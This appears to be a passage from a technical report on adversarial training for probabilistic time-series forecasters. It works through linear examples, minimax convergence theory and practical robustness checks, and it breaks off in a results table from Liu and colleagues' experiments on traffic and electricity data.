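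The defender can minimise an upper bound on the error, since lowering the bound also limits the error. Maximising it doesn't work for the attacker, because the bound can rise without the classifier making a mistake. We can put numbers on an example from Robey and colleagues with ten classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class at 0.11, one rival at 0.09 and the other eight at 0.10. Another leaves the correct class at 0.49 and one rival at 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first perturbation and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the first, even though only the second causes a misclassification.

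Their remedy is to have the attacker maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier errs. On CIFAR10, with standard ten-step PGD training, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training. With the margin-based attacker, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. The best checkpoints are about equally good, so the improvement is in stability late in training. The method takes more computation because the attack runs a separate search for every wrong class.

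Only part of this argument applies to forecasting. The log-probability is smooth and is itself a reasonable measure of forecast quality, not a surrogate for a right-or-wrong error, so an attacker could maximise a probabilistic forecaster's loss directly with no disadvantage. Forecasting therefore doesn't need a general-sum game in the way classification may.

What does carry over is the rule that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the harm, so that success by its own measure guarantees real damage. The generator's payoff turns out to meet a weak version of that rule. For a given payoff P = r² + s², the forecaster's loss is smallest when the payoff is all spread and no miss, which gives

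$$-\log p \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log P + 0.919 .$$

The bound is 1.96 for the vague miss and 1.38 for the confident one, and the actual losses, 2.11 and 4.73, are both above it. So a large payoff on a window guarantees some loss, but quadrupling the payoff raises the bound by only 0.69. The bound also applies to one perturbation at a time, whereas the generator maximises an average, which a few very large errors can dominate while most windows are hardly affected.

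### Shrinking the weight

The second case fixes the spread across all inputs, so the players' interests are directly opposed and attention can turn to the forecast itself. Suppose hourly demand, measured as a deviation from its average, follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + e,$$

where e is a bell-curve shock with variance 0.19. The series then has variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. The forecaster multiplies the latest reading by a weight w. On clean data the best weight is 0.9, and the average squared error is 0.19, all of it from the shock.

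Now let an attacker change the reading by at most ε, and suppose the attacker knows the outcome, as PGD does during training. The change shifts the forecast by up to ε|w|, and the attacker always shifts it away from the truth. The squared error becomes

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\left(x_{t+1}-w(x_t+\delta)\right)^2=\left(|x_{t+1}-wx_t|+\varepsilon|w|\right)^2 .$$

Without an attack, the error has variance v = (0.9 − w)² + 0.19. The average size of a bell-curve variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its spread. Expanding the square and averaging gives

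$$J(w) = v + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon|w|\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon^2w^2 .$$

Suppose ε = 0.5, half a standard deviation of the series. At w = 0.9 the three terms are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.20, for a total of 0.71. The total is smallest at w = 0.66, where the terms are 0.25, 0.26 and 0.11, for a total of 0.62. Reducing the weight from 0.9 to 0.66 raises the clean error from 0.19 to 0.25, but it lowers the total because the attacker's perturbation changes the forecast less.

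*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the same error formula for any number of independent, normally distributed inputs and a limit on the Euclidean norm of the perturbation. The robust forecaster divides every true weight by 1 + γ, where γ is determined by two equations. In this example γ = 0.358, so the robust weight is 0.9/1.358 = 0.66, as expected.

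*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) extends the analysis to correlated inputs, which suits time series better, and to other norms. It proves that a simple method comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible worst-case error. For a Euclidean limit, the method is ridge regression, which adds ε² times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Here it gives w = 0.9/(1 + 0.25) = 0.72 and a worst-case error of 0.623, which is less than 1% above the minimum, although the theorem's constant allows a far larger gap.

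Training on random changes of ±0.5 would also produce the weight 0.72, so with a single input, noise training is nearly as good as training against a perfect attacker. This is consistent with the earlier argument against noise, which depends on random changes to many inputs cancelling out.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for linear models. The inner maximisation can always be solved exactly, which leaves each residual plus ε times a norm of the weights. The remaining problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The budget's norm determines which norm of the weights appears. A Euclidean budget gives the Euclidean norm and results much like ridge regression. A cap on each value, the kind of limit Liu and colleagues set for their attacker, gives the sum of absolute weights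 and resembles the Lasso, which can set some weights to exactly zero. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients, the Lasso and adversarial training with a capped budget produced almost indistinguishable weights across the whole range of settings. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025), which extends the idea to nonlinear kernel methods, treats the ridge connection as well established.

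Ribeiro and colleagues also give the budget beyond which the best linear forecaster ignores its inputs and always predicts the average. For a long record of the example series, this threshold is 0.9/0.80 = 1.13.

In multivariate forecasting, limiting how many series the attacker can change alters the penalty. If the attacker can change only κ series, and the forecaster uses one reading from each, the attacker can shift the forecast by at most ε times the sum of the κ *largest* absolute weights. If two meters give identical readings, a forecaster can put a weight of 0.6 on one or 0.3 on each and produce the same clean forecasts. Splitting the weight halves the maximum shift from these meters when the attacker can alter only one of them, but makes no difference when the attacker can alter both. Training with a small κ can therefore favour spreading weight over redundant series, while training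 with a large κ requires reducing their total weight to gain protection.

These results assume unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues find that adversarial training raises a linear model's clean error when data are plentiful, but lowers it when the model has more parameters than training examples. Adversarial training limits the weights, which prevents the model from fitting noise, so some of the benefit is unrelated to attackers. Ribeiro and colleagues add that, when data are scarce and the budget is small enough, the model still fits its training data perfectly, and adversarial training only selects the perfect fit with the smallest weights. If adversarial training lowers clean error, the original model may therefore have been under-regularised.

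*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) starts from the same formula, up to a factor of two, to track a linear model's error throughout training instead of only at the end.

### Widening the forecast

A probabilistic forecaster also chooses a spread. For a bell curve, the spread that gives the highest average log-probability is the square root of the average squared error in training. This is √0.19 = 0.44 on clean data and √0.62 = 0.79 against the attacker that knows the outcome.

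A nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 spreads on either side of the mean, so it grows from ±0.72 to ±1.29. On clean data the robust forecaster's errors have a spread of 0.50, so the wider interval contains about 99% of outcomes. An electricity supplier that sizes its reserves by the interval would hold 80% more, whether or not anyone attacks. Under the worst attack, the wider interval still covers 95% of outcomes, compared with 46% for the undefended forecaster's interval.

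The wider spread accounts for much of the protection. Under attack, the undefended forecaster's average loss is 1.95 and the fully defended one's is 1.18. Keeping the weight at 0.9 and widening the spread to match the attacked errors would bring the loss down to 1.24 without improving the point forecast. Cutting the weight to 0.66 and leaving the spread at 0.44 would bring it down only to 1.72.

A better score for the predictive distribution under attack is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster resists the attack, because its predictive distribution may just have become wider. Liu and colleagues' electricity results are consistent with this explanation. Under their heaviest deterministic attack, the mini-max defence gave a better quantile loss but a worse average percentage error than no defence. Reporting interval coverage and width on clean data would help to distinguish resistance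 from wider predictions.

Recalibrating the robust forecaster's intervals on clean data would correct the overcoverage, narrowing the spread to 0.50 and restoring 90% coverage. But it would also raise the loss under attack from 1.18 to 1.47, because the extra width is part of the defence.

### An attacker who doesn't know the outcome

The attacker in the second case sees the shock e in advance, but the perturbation generator sees only the window. For a given reading x, the squared error the generator can expect is

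$$\left((0.9-w)x - w\delta\right)^2 + 0.19 .$$

The generator's best move makes the two terms inside the bracket add up. Averaging over x then gives

$$K(w) = 0.19 + (0.9-w)^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon|w|\,|0.9-w| + \varepsilon^2w^2 .$$

This differs from J(w) in the third term. An attacker who knows the outcome can increase any error, including errors caused by the shock. The generator can increase only errors predictable from x, and at w = 0.9 there are none.

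That removes the reason to shrink the weight. Lowering it from 0.9 by a small amount h reduces the last term by 1.8ε²h but increases the third by 1.8ε√(2/π)h, because it creates a predictable error for the generator to exploit. The increase is larger than the reduction when ε is below √(2/π), about 0.80, so the best weight stays at exactly 0.9 and the only defence is a wider spread. At ε = 0.5, the average error is 0.19 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.39 and the spread rises to 0.63.

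| Size limit ε | Weight and spread, attacker knows outcome | Weight and spread, attacker sees only the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.44 | 0.90, 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.86, 0.51 | 0.90, 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.17, 0.99 | 0.45, 0.96 |

The second meter in the earlier traced example lost weight because the generator's changes there did not depend on the reading. An optimal generator's changes do. If the weight is below 0.9, the generator pushes positive readings down and negative readings up, and the forecaster responds by raising the weight. If the weight is above 0.9, the generator does the opposite and the forecaster lowers the weight. These effects balance at 0.9, but training may not settle there. If each player in turn adopts its complete best response, the weight alternates between about 1.20 and 0.61 indefinitely.

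Which attacker should a defender train against? The table below gives the average loss of three forecasters in the example with ε = 0.5.

| Trained against | Clean | Attacker sees only the window | Attacker knows outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.59 | 1.12 | 1.95 |
| Attacker who sees only the window | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Attacker who knows the outcome | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.18 |

Each forecaster does best under the conditions it was trained for. Training against the stronger attacker increases error against the weaker one, and the spread is only part of the reason. The smaller weight also raises the average squared error against the window-only attacker, from 0.39 at the original weight of 0.9 to 0.48 at 0.66. Shrinking the weight to withstand an impossible attack therefore makes the forecasts worse under an attack that could happen.

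*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) calls it sensible to assume that the attacker has no access to the future value. It measures robustness by how far an attack can move the prediction from the true underlying relationship, which excludes the shock. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) also studies attacks on future inputs and describes its similar measure as widely adopted. The 2025 paper further shows that a small error by its measure limits the error against an attacker who knows the outcome. In absolute error, knowing the outcome adds at most the average size of the shock. In the example with w = 0.9, the attacker who sees only the window moves the forecast 0.45 from the true relationship, the average shock is 0.35, and the attacker who knows the outcome causes an average error of exactly their sum, 0.80.

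Real attackers may be weaker still. Tokgoz and colleagues point out that historical data usually sit in secure systems, and that an attacker on a live stream has to act before collecting the full record. Their attacker does use the forecaster's uncertainty, choosing when to strike by the width of its prediction interval. The attacker is meant to strike when the model is confident, but the rule as printed triggers an attack when the interval is unusually wide, which normally means the model is uncertain.

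A forecaster still has reason to prepare for more than the window-only attacker, because some attackers know things about the future that the forecaster doesn't. A factory manager who plans to shut a plant tomorrow knows part of the shock in tomorrow's electricity demand, and a trader with inside information knows part of the next move in a share price. Such people fall between the two columns of the table, and they may have the strongest motive to tamper.

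The way a test is scored can also give the attacker hindsight. Liu and colleagues build their attacks without the outcome, aiming for either half or double the model's original forecast, then run both and report the larger error. They don't specify whether they take the larger error over the whole test set, which keeps the attacker ignorant of the outcome, or for each window, which means choosing each attack's direction after seeing the outcome. In the one-input example, where an attack can only go up or down, choosing for each window is equivalent to having an attacker who knows the outcome, and the measured squared error for a weight of 0.9 would be 0.71 instead of 0.39.

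## Convergence theory: what is proved and what is not

In the one-input example, a formula gives the best weight directly. A neural forecaster has to find its parameters by small gradient steps while the generator changes the training data. When a model trains alone on fixed data, small enough steps normally lower the loss until it levels off. The forecaster and the generator share no single loss that both are lowering, so their parameters can cycle indefinitely or diverge.

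### Four things that could converge

"Convergence" can mean that the training loss stops changing, that training reaches a stationary point (where all gradients are zero), that it reaches an equilibrium (where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone), or that the forecaster's worst-case error becomes low. Users care about worst-case error, and none of the other three kinds of convergence guarantees that it will be low.

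A loss can level off because the generator has stopped learning or because part of it never learned. The switch weights γ, for example, never learn in an implementation that follows the published defence literally.

A stationary point can also be the generator's worst option. Take the one-input forecaster with a size limit of 0.5 and an opponent that sees only the window. Suppose the weight is 0.9 and the spread is 0.44, the best values for clean data, and a deterministic generator currently adds δ = 0. The expected squared error is 0.19 + 0.81δ², which has zero slope at δ = 0, so the generator doesn't move. The forecaster doesn't move either, because it already fits the data it receives. Yet changing δ to 0.5 or −0.5 would raise the error from 0.19 to 0.39. A generator that draws δ at random would move away from this point, because widening the spread of δ increases the expected error.

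An equilibrium rules out this kind of failure, but the error at an equilibrium can still be high. In the same example, the error is 0.39, twice the clean error. An equilibrium also covers only perturbations the generator can produce.

### Who commits first

The definition of equilibrium assumes that the players move simultaneously. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that adversarial training is a sequential game, in which one player picks a model and the other then picks the noise, knowing the model. Their example, the payoff sin(θ + φ), has no equilibrium. Whoever moves second can set the sum to any value, so the payoff is 1 if the minimising player moves first and −1 if the maximising player does.

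The order of play can also matter in forecasting. Suppose again that two meters have identical readings, now with a total weight of 0.9 and an attacker who can change one of them by ε. If the forecaster commits first, it splits the weight evenly and the attacker shifts the forecast by 0.45ε. If the attacker commits first, say to the first meter, the forecaster puts all its weight on the second and the attack doesn't change the forecast.

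The gap closes if the attacker can randomise. An attacker who commits to choosing between the meters by coin toss causes an average shift of 0.45ε against any split with non-negative weights, the same as when the forecaster commits first. This is an instance of the minimax theorem, under which the order of commitment makes no difference if the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's. The average damage is linear in the probabilities that the generator assigns to perturbations, so a generator free to choose any distribution would satisfy the concavity condition. In practice the generator adjusts network parameters φ, and the damage need not be concave in φ. A neural forecaster's loss also isn't convex in its parameters θ.

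In deployment the forecaster commits first, because its parameters are fixed before an attack begins. Liu and colleagues write a single formula with the generator's choice on the outside and the forecaster's on the inside, so taken literally the generator commits first. For any shared loss, that order cannot give a higher value than the deployment order, and it may give a much lower one. Their pseudocode alternates between the two players, so it imposes neither order. Which order it resembles depends on the players' relative speed.

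### A game that never settles

The simplest game with this problem has the payoff f = θφ. The forecaster changes θ to lower f, and the generator changes φ to raise f. Roughly, θ could be the forecaster's weight on a meter and φ the shift that the generator adds to the reading. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0.

With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates are

$$\theta' = \theta - 0.1\phi, \qquad \phi' = \phi + 0.1\theta .$$

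Squaring and adding gives θ′² + φ′² = 1.01(θ² + φ²). Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.64. The pair (θ, φ) spirals outward, and a smaller step size only slows the spiral.

With alternating updates, the forecaster responds to the new φ, so the second term in its update becomes −0.1φ′. The quantity θ² + φ² + 0.1θφ then stays exactly constant. Starting from θ = 1 and φ = 0, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 rounds, at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03.

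We now subtract φ²/2 from the payoff to penalise the generator for large values of φ. This table gives the distance from the solution after 100 rounds, starting from a distance of 1.

| Updates | f = θφ | f = θφ − φ²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 0.008 |
| Alternating | 0.98 | 0.004 |

The added curvature makes both versions converge, though for simultaneous updates it must be strong enough. With a penalty of cφ²/2 and a step of 0.1, simultaneous updates converge only if c is above 0.1. The published forecasting defence has no penalty on the size of the perturbation, but adding one would give it this kind of curvature.

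In the circling case, the result also depends on when training stops. If a test-time attacker can choose any φ between −1 and 1, the worst-case payoff for a fixed θ is |θ|. Under alternating updates, this payoff is 0.02 after 15 rounds and back to 1.00 after 31. Averaging θ over a full turn would give a value close to zero. Averaging is a standard remedy in games with a convex-concave payoff, but it has no comparable guarantee for neural networks.

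### Danskin's theorem and the likelihood step

The usual justification for adversarial training is a theorem that the mathematician John Danskin proved in the 1960s. Let

$$\Phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, \delta)$$

be the worst-case loss on a window, where the set S of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and L and its gradient in θ are continuous. If you move θ in a direction v, the rate at which Φ changes is the largest value of ∇_θL(θ, δ\*)·v over all the worst perturbations δ\*. When there is only one worst perturbation, this simplifies to

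$$\nabla \Phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*).$$

So a program can find the worst perturbation, treat it as constant and take an ordinary gradient step, without working out how the worst perturbation would shift as θ changes.

We can check this on the one-input forecaster. Let the reading be 1, the outcome 1.5, the weight 0.9 and the size limit 0.5. The worst change is −0.5, which lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.45 and makes the error 1.05. If we hold the change fixed, the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is −2 × 1.05 × 0.5 = −1.05. The worst-case loss as a function of the weight is (1.5 − 0.5w)², whose slope at 0.9 is also −1.05.

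The shortcut can fail when two perturbations tie. Suppose the reading and the outcome are both zero, and the forecaster has a constant term a, currently zero, and the weight w of 0.9. Changes of +0.5 and −0.5 both give a squared error of 0.2025. If the program picks +0.5, the slopes are 0.9 for a and 0.45 for w, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves a to −0.09 and w to 0.855. The error at +0.5 falls, but the error at −0.5 rises to 0.268 and becomes the new worst case. Any positive learning rate would raise the worst-case error. Averaging the slopes from the two tied changes would leave a unchanged and lower w, which reduces the worst-case error to 0.183.

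Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues made this point in 2023 in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, with a counterexample to a corollary in the paper by Mądry and colleagues. The corollary held that the gradient at a worst perturbation always gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues use several strong perturbations to find a direction that does. The problem is less serious over many steps than in a single step. In the tied example, a program that picks each side equally often moves *a* back and forth but lowers *w* on average.

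The alternating defence violates more basic conditions. Its perturbations have no size limit, so S isn't bounded. Danskin's theorem also requires an exact maximum, and even with clipping, a few gradient steps on a generator shared by all windows won't usually find the worst perturbation for each window.

The theorem also requires both players to use the same loss, which they don't here. Even a perfect generator would find the perturbation that does the most damage in squared error, and the forecaster would then follow the gradient of its log-probability. In general, that isn't the gradient of the worst-case squared error or of the worst-case log-probability. A small enough likelihood step does lower the forecaster's average loss under the current generator.

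Finding only an approximate maximum is less of a problem than optimising a different objective. Jin and colleagues analyse gradient descent with an attack that always comes within a known shortfall of the true maximum. They assume the loss is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) and smooth (its gradient changes at a rate of at most M). The squared gradient of a smoothed version of Φ then falls towards a floor of 4M times the shortfall, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. The shortfall is unknown for neural forecasters, but in the earlier example with outcomes of 2.5 and 1.5, the best generator fell short of PGD by 0.15 in squared error. With M = 1, that would put the floor at 0.6, which makes the guarantee uninformative if the squared gradient is already about that size.

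### Guarantees for gradient descent ascent

Solving the attack fully in every round takes a lot of computation, so many programs take one step for each player. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) proves that this can work if the maximising player moves fast enough. The players update simultaneously and share a single payoff. The payoff can have any smooth shape in θ, but it must be concave in φ, which must stay in a bounded convex set.

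The best case is strong concavity, where the payoff curves downwards in φ by at least a fixed amount. Let C be M divided by that amount. The generator's step size is proportional to 1/M and the forecaster's to 1/(C²M), so with C = 10 the forecaster's step size is about 100 times smaller. The number of gradient evaluations needed to bring the slope of Φ below a tolerance ζ grows as C²/ζ² with exact gradients and as C³/ζ⁴ with sampled ones.

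The proof shows that the generator stays close to its best response, which moves slowly because the forecaster does. Each round shrinks the generator's distance from the best response by a fixed factor, and the forecaster's step adds a little back. On average, this distance is small enough for the forecaster's steps to lower Φ.

Without strong concavity, the best response can jump when θ barely changes. The computation required then grows as 1/ζ⁶ with exact gradients and 1/ζ⁸ with sampled ones, so making the tolerance ten times smaller takes up to a hundred million times more computation. Φ can also have corners. In the product game with φ between −1 and 1, Φ is |θ|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution. Requiring a small slope at θ itself is therefore too strict, so Lin and colleagues instead require θ to be close to a point where Φ has a small slope.

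These theorems guarantee only that training reaches a good θ at some point. The algorithm returns the θ from a randomly chosen round, and the θ from the last round may be bad. The generator can also keep moving after the forecaster has nearly settled. The result is therefore consistent with the product game, where the final values don't converge but θ repeatedly passes close to zero.

The concavity assumption is a serious obstacle in forecasting. For the one-input forecaster with a weight of 0.9, the damage is 0.19 + 0.81δ², which curves upwards in δ. Subtracting a penalty λδ² makes it concave once λ exceeds 0.81, but the best change for an opponent who sees only the window is then zero, and training reverts to clean data. An opponent who knows the outcome would still attack, because it knows which direction increases the error. Lin and colleagues use a penalty of this kind in their experiments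 on image classifiers. In those experiments, one attack step per model step with a learning-rate ratio of 20 reached higher accuracy in the same time than 20 attack steps per model step with equal rates.

Jin and colleagues drop the concavity requirement and ask where gradient descent ascent can end up. They define a local minimax point, at which the second player is at a local maximum and the first player cannot gain from a small move once the second has made a small response. Their example is f = −x² + 5xy − y², where the first player chooses x to minimise f and the second chooses y to maximise it. If y stays at zero, moving x away from zero lowers f, so the origin isn't an equilibrium even locally. It is still a local minimax point, because if x moves, the second player's best response is y = 2.5x, and f rises from 0 to 5.25x².

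Whether training finds this point depends on the players' relative learning rates. With very small steps, the pair settles at the origin if y has the higher rate, circles it if the rates are equal, and moves away if y has the lower rate. More generally, Jin and colleagues prove that as the ratio of the second player's rate to the first's grows without limit, the stable end points are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. At any fixed ratio, some games have stable end points that are not local minimax points.

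A local minimax point may not exist, even though a global one always does for a continuous payoff on closed and bounded sets. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets local minimax points as robust optimisation by the first player against infinitesimal changes, so a forecaster at such a point may still be vulnerable to a perturbation far from any the generator produced.

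### Hard games and endless cycles

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. In 2020, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete when linear constraints tie the players' choices together. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete. Daskalakis and his colleagues also proved that any method that uses only function values and gradients needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

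Those constraints limit the result's relevance here, because the forecaster's parameters don't restrict the generator's. In 2025, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding a symmetric solution of a symmetric game is PPAD-complete even for quadratic payoffs. But a forecaster and its generator are not interchangeable, so their game is not symmetric. Both theorems are about the hardest games of their type, and a particular forecaster may be much easier to train, as linear models are.

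A bad training procedure can also fail on an easy game. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues studied a linear classifier with some features that an attacker can overturn and some that it cannot. The game has a single equilibrium, where the classifier is robust, but training may never reach it if the players take turns adopting their full best response to each other.

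An example with one weak feature shows why. The feature averages +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker turns +0.3 into −0.2. Retrained on that data, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then pushes the other way, to +0.8, and the weight becomes positive again. The robust weight is zero, but each retraining moves the weight past zero to the opposite sign.

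The forecasting weight that alternates between 1.20 and 0.61 is a similar case. Both cases matter for the published defence because its pseudocode has each player optimise completely before the other moves. It is safer to interpret the pseudocode as using small steps, which can still circle but don't jump straight from one extreme to the other.

### The closest theorem for time series

Liu and colleagues give no convergence theorem for their defence. The nearest result for time series is for classification, in Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*. Their framework, RO-TS, trains a network to label a record, such as a heart trace, correctly despite changes to it. In this report's notation, with y_i as the label of record x_i, the problem is

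$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) + \lambda \log k(x_i, x_i+\delta_i)\right].$$

The second term replaces a hard limit on size. The function k, called the global alignment kernel, measures how similar two records are when time can stretch. An alignment pairs the time steps of one record with those of the other in order, and one step can be paired with several. A spike that arrives an hour late can match the original spike, even though the records are far apart under a point-by-point distance. The kernel sums exp(−distance/ν) over all alignments, where ν sets the scale.

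Two three-step records already have 13 alignments, and the number grows very quickly with length. An exact calculation takes time proportional to the square of the length, and the attack needs it at every step. Sampling a few alignments is cheaper and gives an unbiased estimate of k, but the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased. The training algorithm, SCAGDA, handles this with a running average u_i for each record. With step sizes a and b, an averaging weight c, and k_π for the scaled contribution of a sampled alignment π, one iteration is

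$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - a\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i),$$

$$u_j \leftarrow (1-c)\,u_j + c\,k_{\pi}(\delta_j),$$

$$\delta_j \leftarrow \delta_j + b\left[\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x_j+\delta_j, y_j) + \lambda\,\frac{\nabla k_{\pi'}(\delta_j)}{u_j}\right].$$

The records i and j are drawn separately at random, as are the alignments π and π′, and the last line uses the updated θ. Instead of using a generator network, the program stores a perturbation for each training record and improves it whenever that record is drawn. For the electricity data of Liu and colleagues, with 5,790 hours and 960 inputs per window, it would store about 5.4 million numbers.

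Let P(θ) be the worst-case objective on the training data. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that after on the order of 1/ζ² iterations, up to a logarithmic factor, P at the final θ is on average within ζ of its global minimum. The running averages become accurate at the same time. This guarantee is much stronger than reaching a stationary point, but it also requires much stronger assumptions.

The most demanding is a two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Write F for the objective. For some m > 0, the condition for the model is

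$$\lVert\nabla_\theta F(\theta,\delta)\rVert^2 \ge 2m\left(F(\theta,\delta) - \min_{\theta'}F(\theta',\delta)\right),$$

with a matching condition for the perturbations. It makes every stationary point a global optimum for the player concerned. The table sets out how each assumption fares for a recurrent probabilistic forecaster trained with the alternating defence.

| Assumption of the theorem | Recurrent forecaster with a sampled loss |
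|---|---|
| No false optimum for the model | Fails in general. The loss (1 − uv)² for two multiplied weights has zero slope at u = v = 0 but isn't at its minimum. |
| No false optimum for the attacker | Fails. The damage 0.19 + 0.81δ² has zero slope at δ = 0, where it is smallest. |
| Objective smooth in θ and in δ | Possible on a bounded region, with a large constant. The log-probability also needs a minimum spread. |
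| Distance terms smooth, with bounded slopes | Doesn't arise, because the defence has no alignment distance. |
| Sampled terms and gradients have bounded variance | Plausible with clipped perturbations, since the forecast noise passes through a finite horizon. |
| Sampled gradients of the loss correct on average | Holds for θ and β. Fails for the switch weights γ. |
| One objective for both players | Fails when the forecaster learns its spread. |

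A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so small sensitivities compound. A factor of 1.05 per step grows to about 350 over the 120 steps of a 96-hour window and a 24-hour horizon. Even if a bound on smoothness exists, it may be too large to be useful.

RO-TS doesn't clearly satisfy the assumptions either. The slope of log k is unbounded as k approaches zero, which happens when a perturbation grows large. The distance between matched points, as printed, is also not differentiable at zero, where the algorithm starts its perturbations. Squaring the distance and putting a hard cap on δ would fix both problems. Deep classifiers can also have false optima.

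The theorem as printed sets the model's step size in proportion to 1/ζ², so a more accurate answer would need larger steps. The proof uses ζ², presumably the intended scaling. Its constants are so large that, with every problem-dependent constant set to 1 and ζ = 0.1, it requires about 17 trillion iterations, before the logarithmic factor. Belkhouja and colleagues ran at most 500, and on most datasets the objective levelled off before about 150. Bounds of this type are often very loose, so the gap isn't evidence against the method, but the theorem doesn't explain why training levelled off so soon. Their classifiers kept more accuracy than those from conventional adversarial training on most of the datasets shown. This is better evidence of robustness than either the theorem or the loss curve, though only for classification.

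### Checks a practitioner can make

No theorem covers the defence, so the most useful check is to attack the finished forecaster. The test should freeze θ and run strong attacks from a fresh start on held-out windows. The probabilistic attack of Liu and colleagues starts from a new random generator, which is better than reusing the one from training. But the new generator has the same sparse layer, so it may miss the same perturbations. The test should also include PGD, which searches differently. Each attack should be given more steps until the attacked error stops rising. The highest error should be reported as a lower bound on the true worst case.

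Restarts can test the generator during training. A restart test pauses the forecaster, trains several new generators from different random starts, and compares their damage with the current generator's on the same windows and within the same budget. If a new generator does much more damage, the forecaster has been training against a weak generator, and the difference is a minimum estimate of how far that generator falls short of the strongest possible one. Close agreement is less informative, because all the generators may share a weakness. Training can then continue with the strongest generator found, or with several drawn at random, which makes it harder for the forecaster to adapt to a single pattern.

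The ratio of attack steps to likelihood steps needs tuning, and theory suggests that the generator should update faster than the forecaster. The number of attack steps per likelihood step can be raised from one to five to twenty, until the error under a fresh attack stops improving. Lowering the forecaster's learning rate has a similar effect without adding attack steps to each round, though training may need more rounds. The training loss is a poor guide to this choice because a weaker generator also lowers it.

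The last decision is which version of the forecaster to keep. In robust overfitting, attacked error on the training data keeps falling while attacked error on new data rises. Robey and colleagues found a late loss of attacked accuracy in PGD-trained image classifiers, and a forecaster may decline in a similar way. Convergence theorems like those above don't rule this out, because they concern the objective being optimised, not performance on new data. The final version should be chosen from regularly saved checkpoints by attacked error on a validation period, with clean error as a second criterion. For time series, the validation period should come after the training period, and the test period later still. The best of many checkpoints tends to look better on the validation period than it really is, so the reported figure should come from the test period, under an attack that played no part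 in the choice.

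## Controlled experiments: does the trained forecaster withstand attack?

In 2022, Liu and colleagues attacked their trained forecasters on four public datasets. When they attacked nine series, the mini-max defence lowered their main forecaster's error on all four datasets, in some cases by more than half. But the defence made forecasts from unattacked data worse on one dataset, and it made a second type of forecaster easier to attack.

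### Four datasets and two attacks

The main forecaster is DeepVAR, a recurrent neural network that predicts a joint normal distribution over all its series at each time step. Liu and colleagues trained it on ten series from each of four datasets. These are Traffic (hourly occupancy of San Francisco car lanes), Electricity (hourly consumption of individual customers), Taxi (half-hourly taxi rides at locations in New York), and Wiki (daily views of Wikipedia pages). The records range from 31 days for Taxi to 792 days for Wiki.

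The attacker tries to change only a small part of the forecast. The target is the last step of the horizon for series 1 on Electricity, Taxi and Wiki, and the last two hours for series 1 and 5 on Traffic. The attacker can change κ series, where κ is one, three, five, seven or nine. The deterministic attack runs PGD and then cuts the perturbation to κ series. The probabilistic attack trains a new sparse-layer generator, the same kind of network that the defence trains against.

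Liu and colleagues compared four versions of the forecaster: one with no defence, one trained on 10% random noise, a smoothed version of the noise-trained one, and one with the mini-max defence. The table gives the wQL of each with nine series attacked, but it includes clean errors only for the undefended and mini-max versions.

| Dataset and attack | Clean: none | Clean: mini-max | Attacked: none | Attacked: noise | Attacked: smoothing | Attacked: mini-max |
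|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, deterministic | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity, deterministic | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
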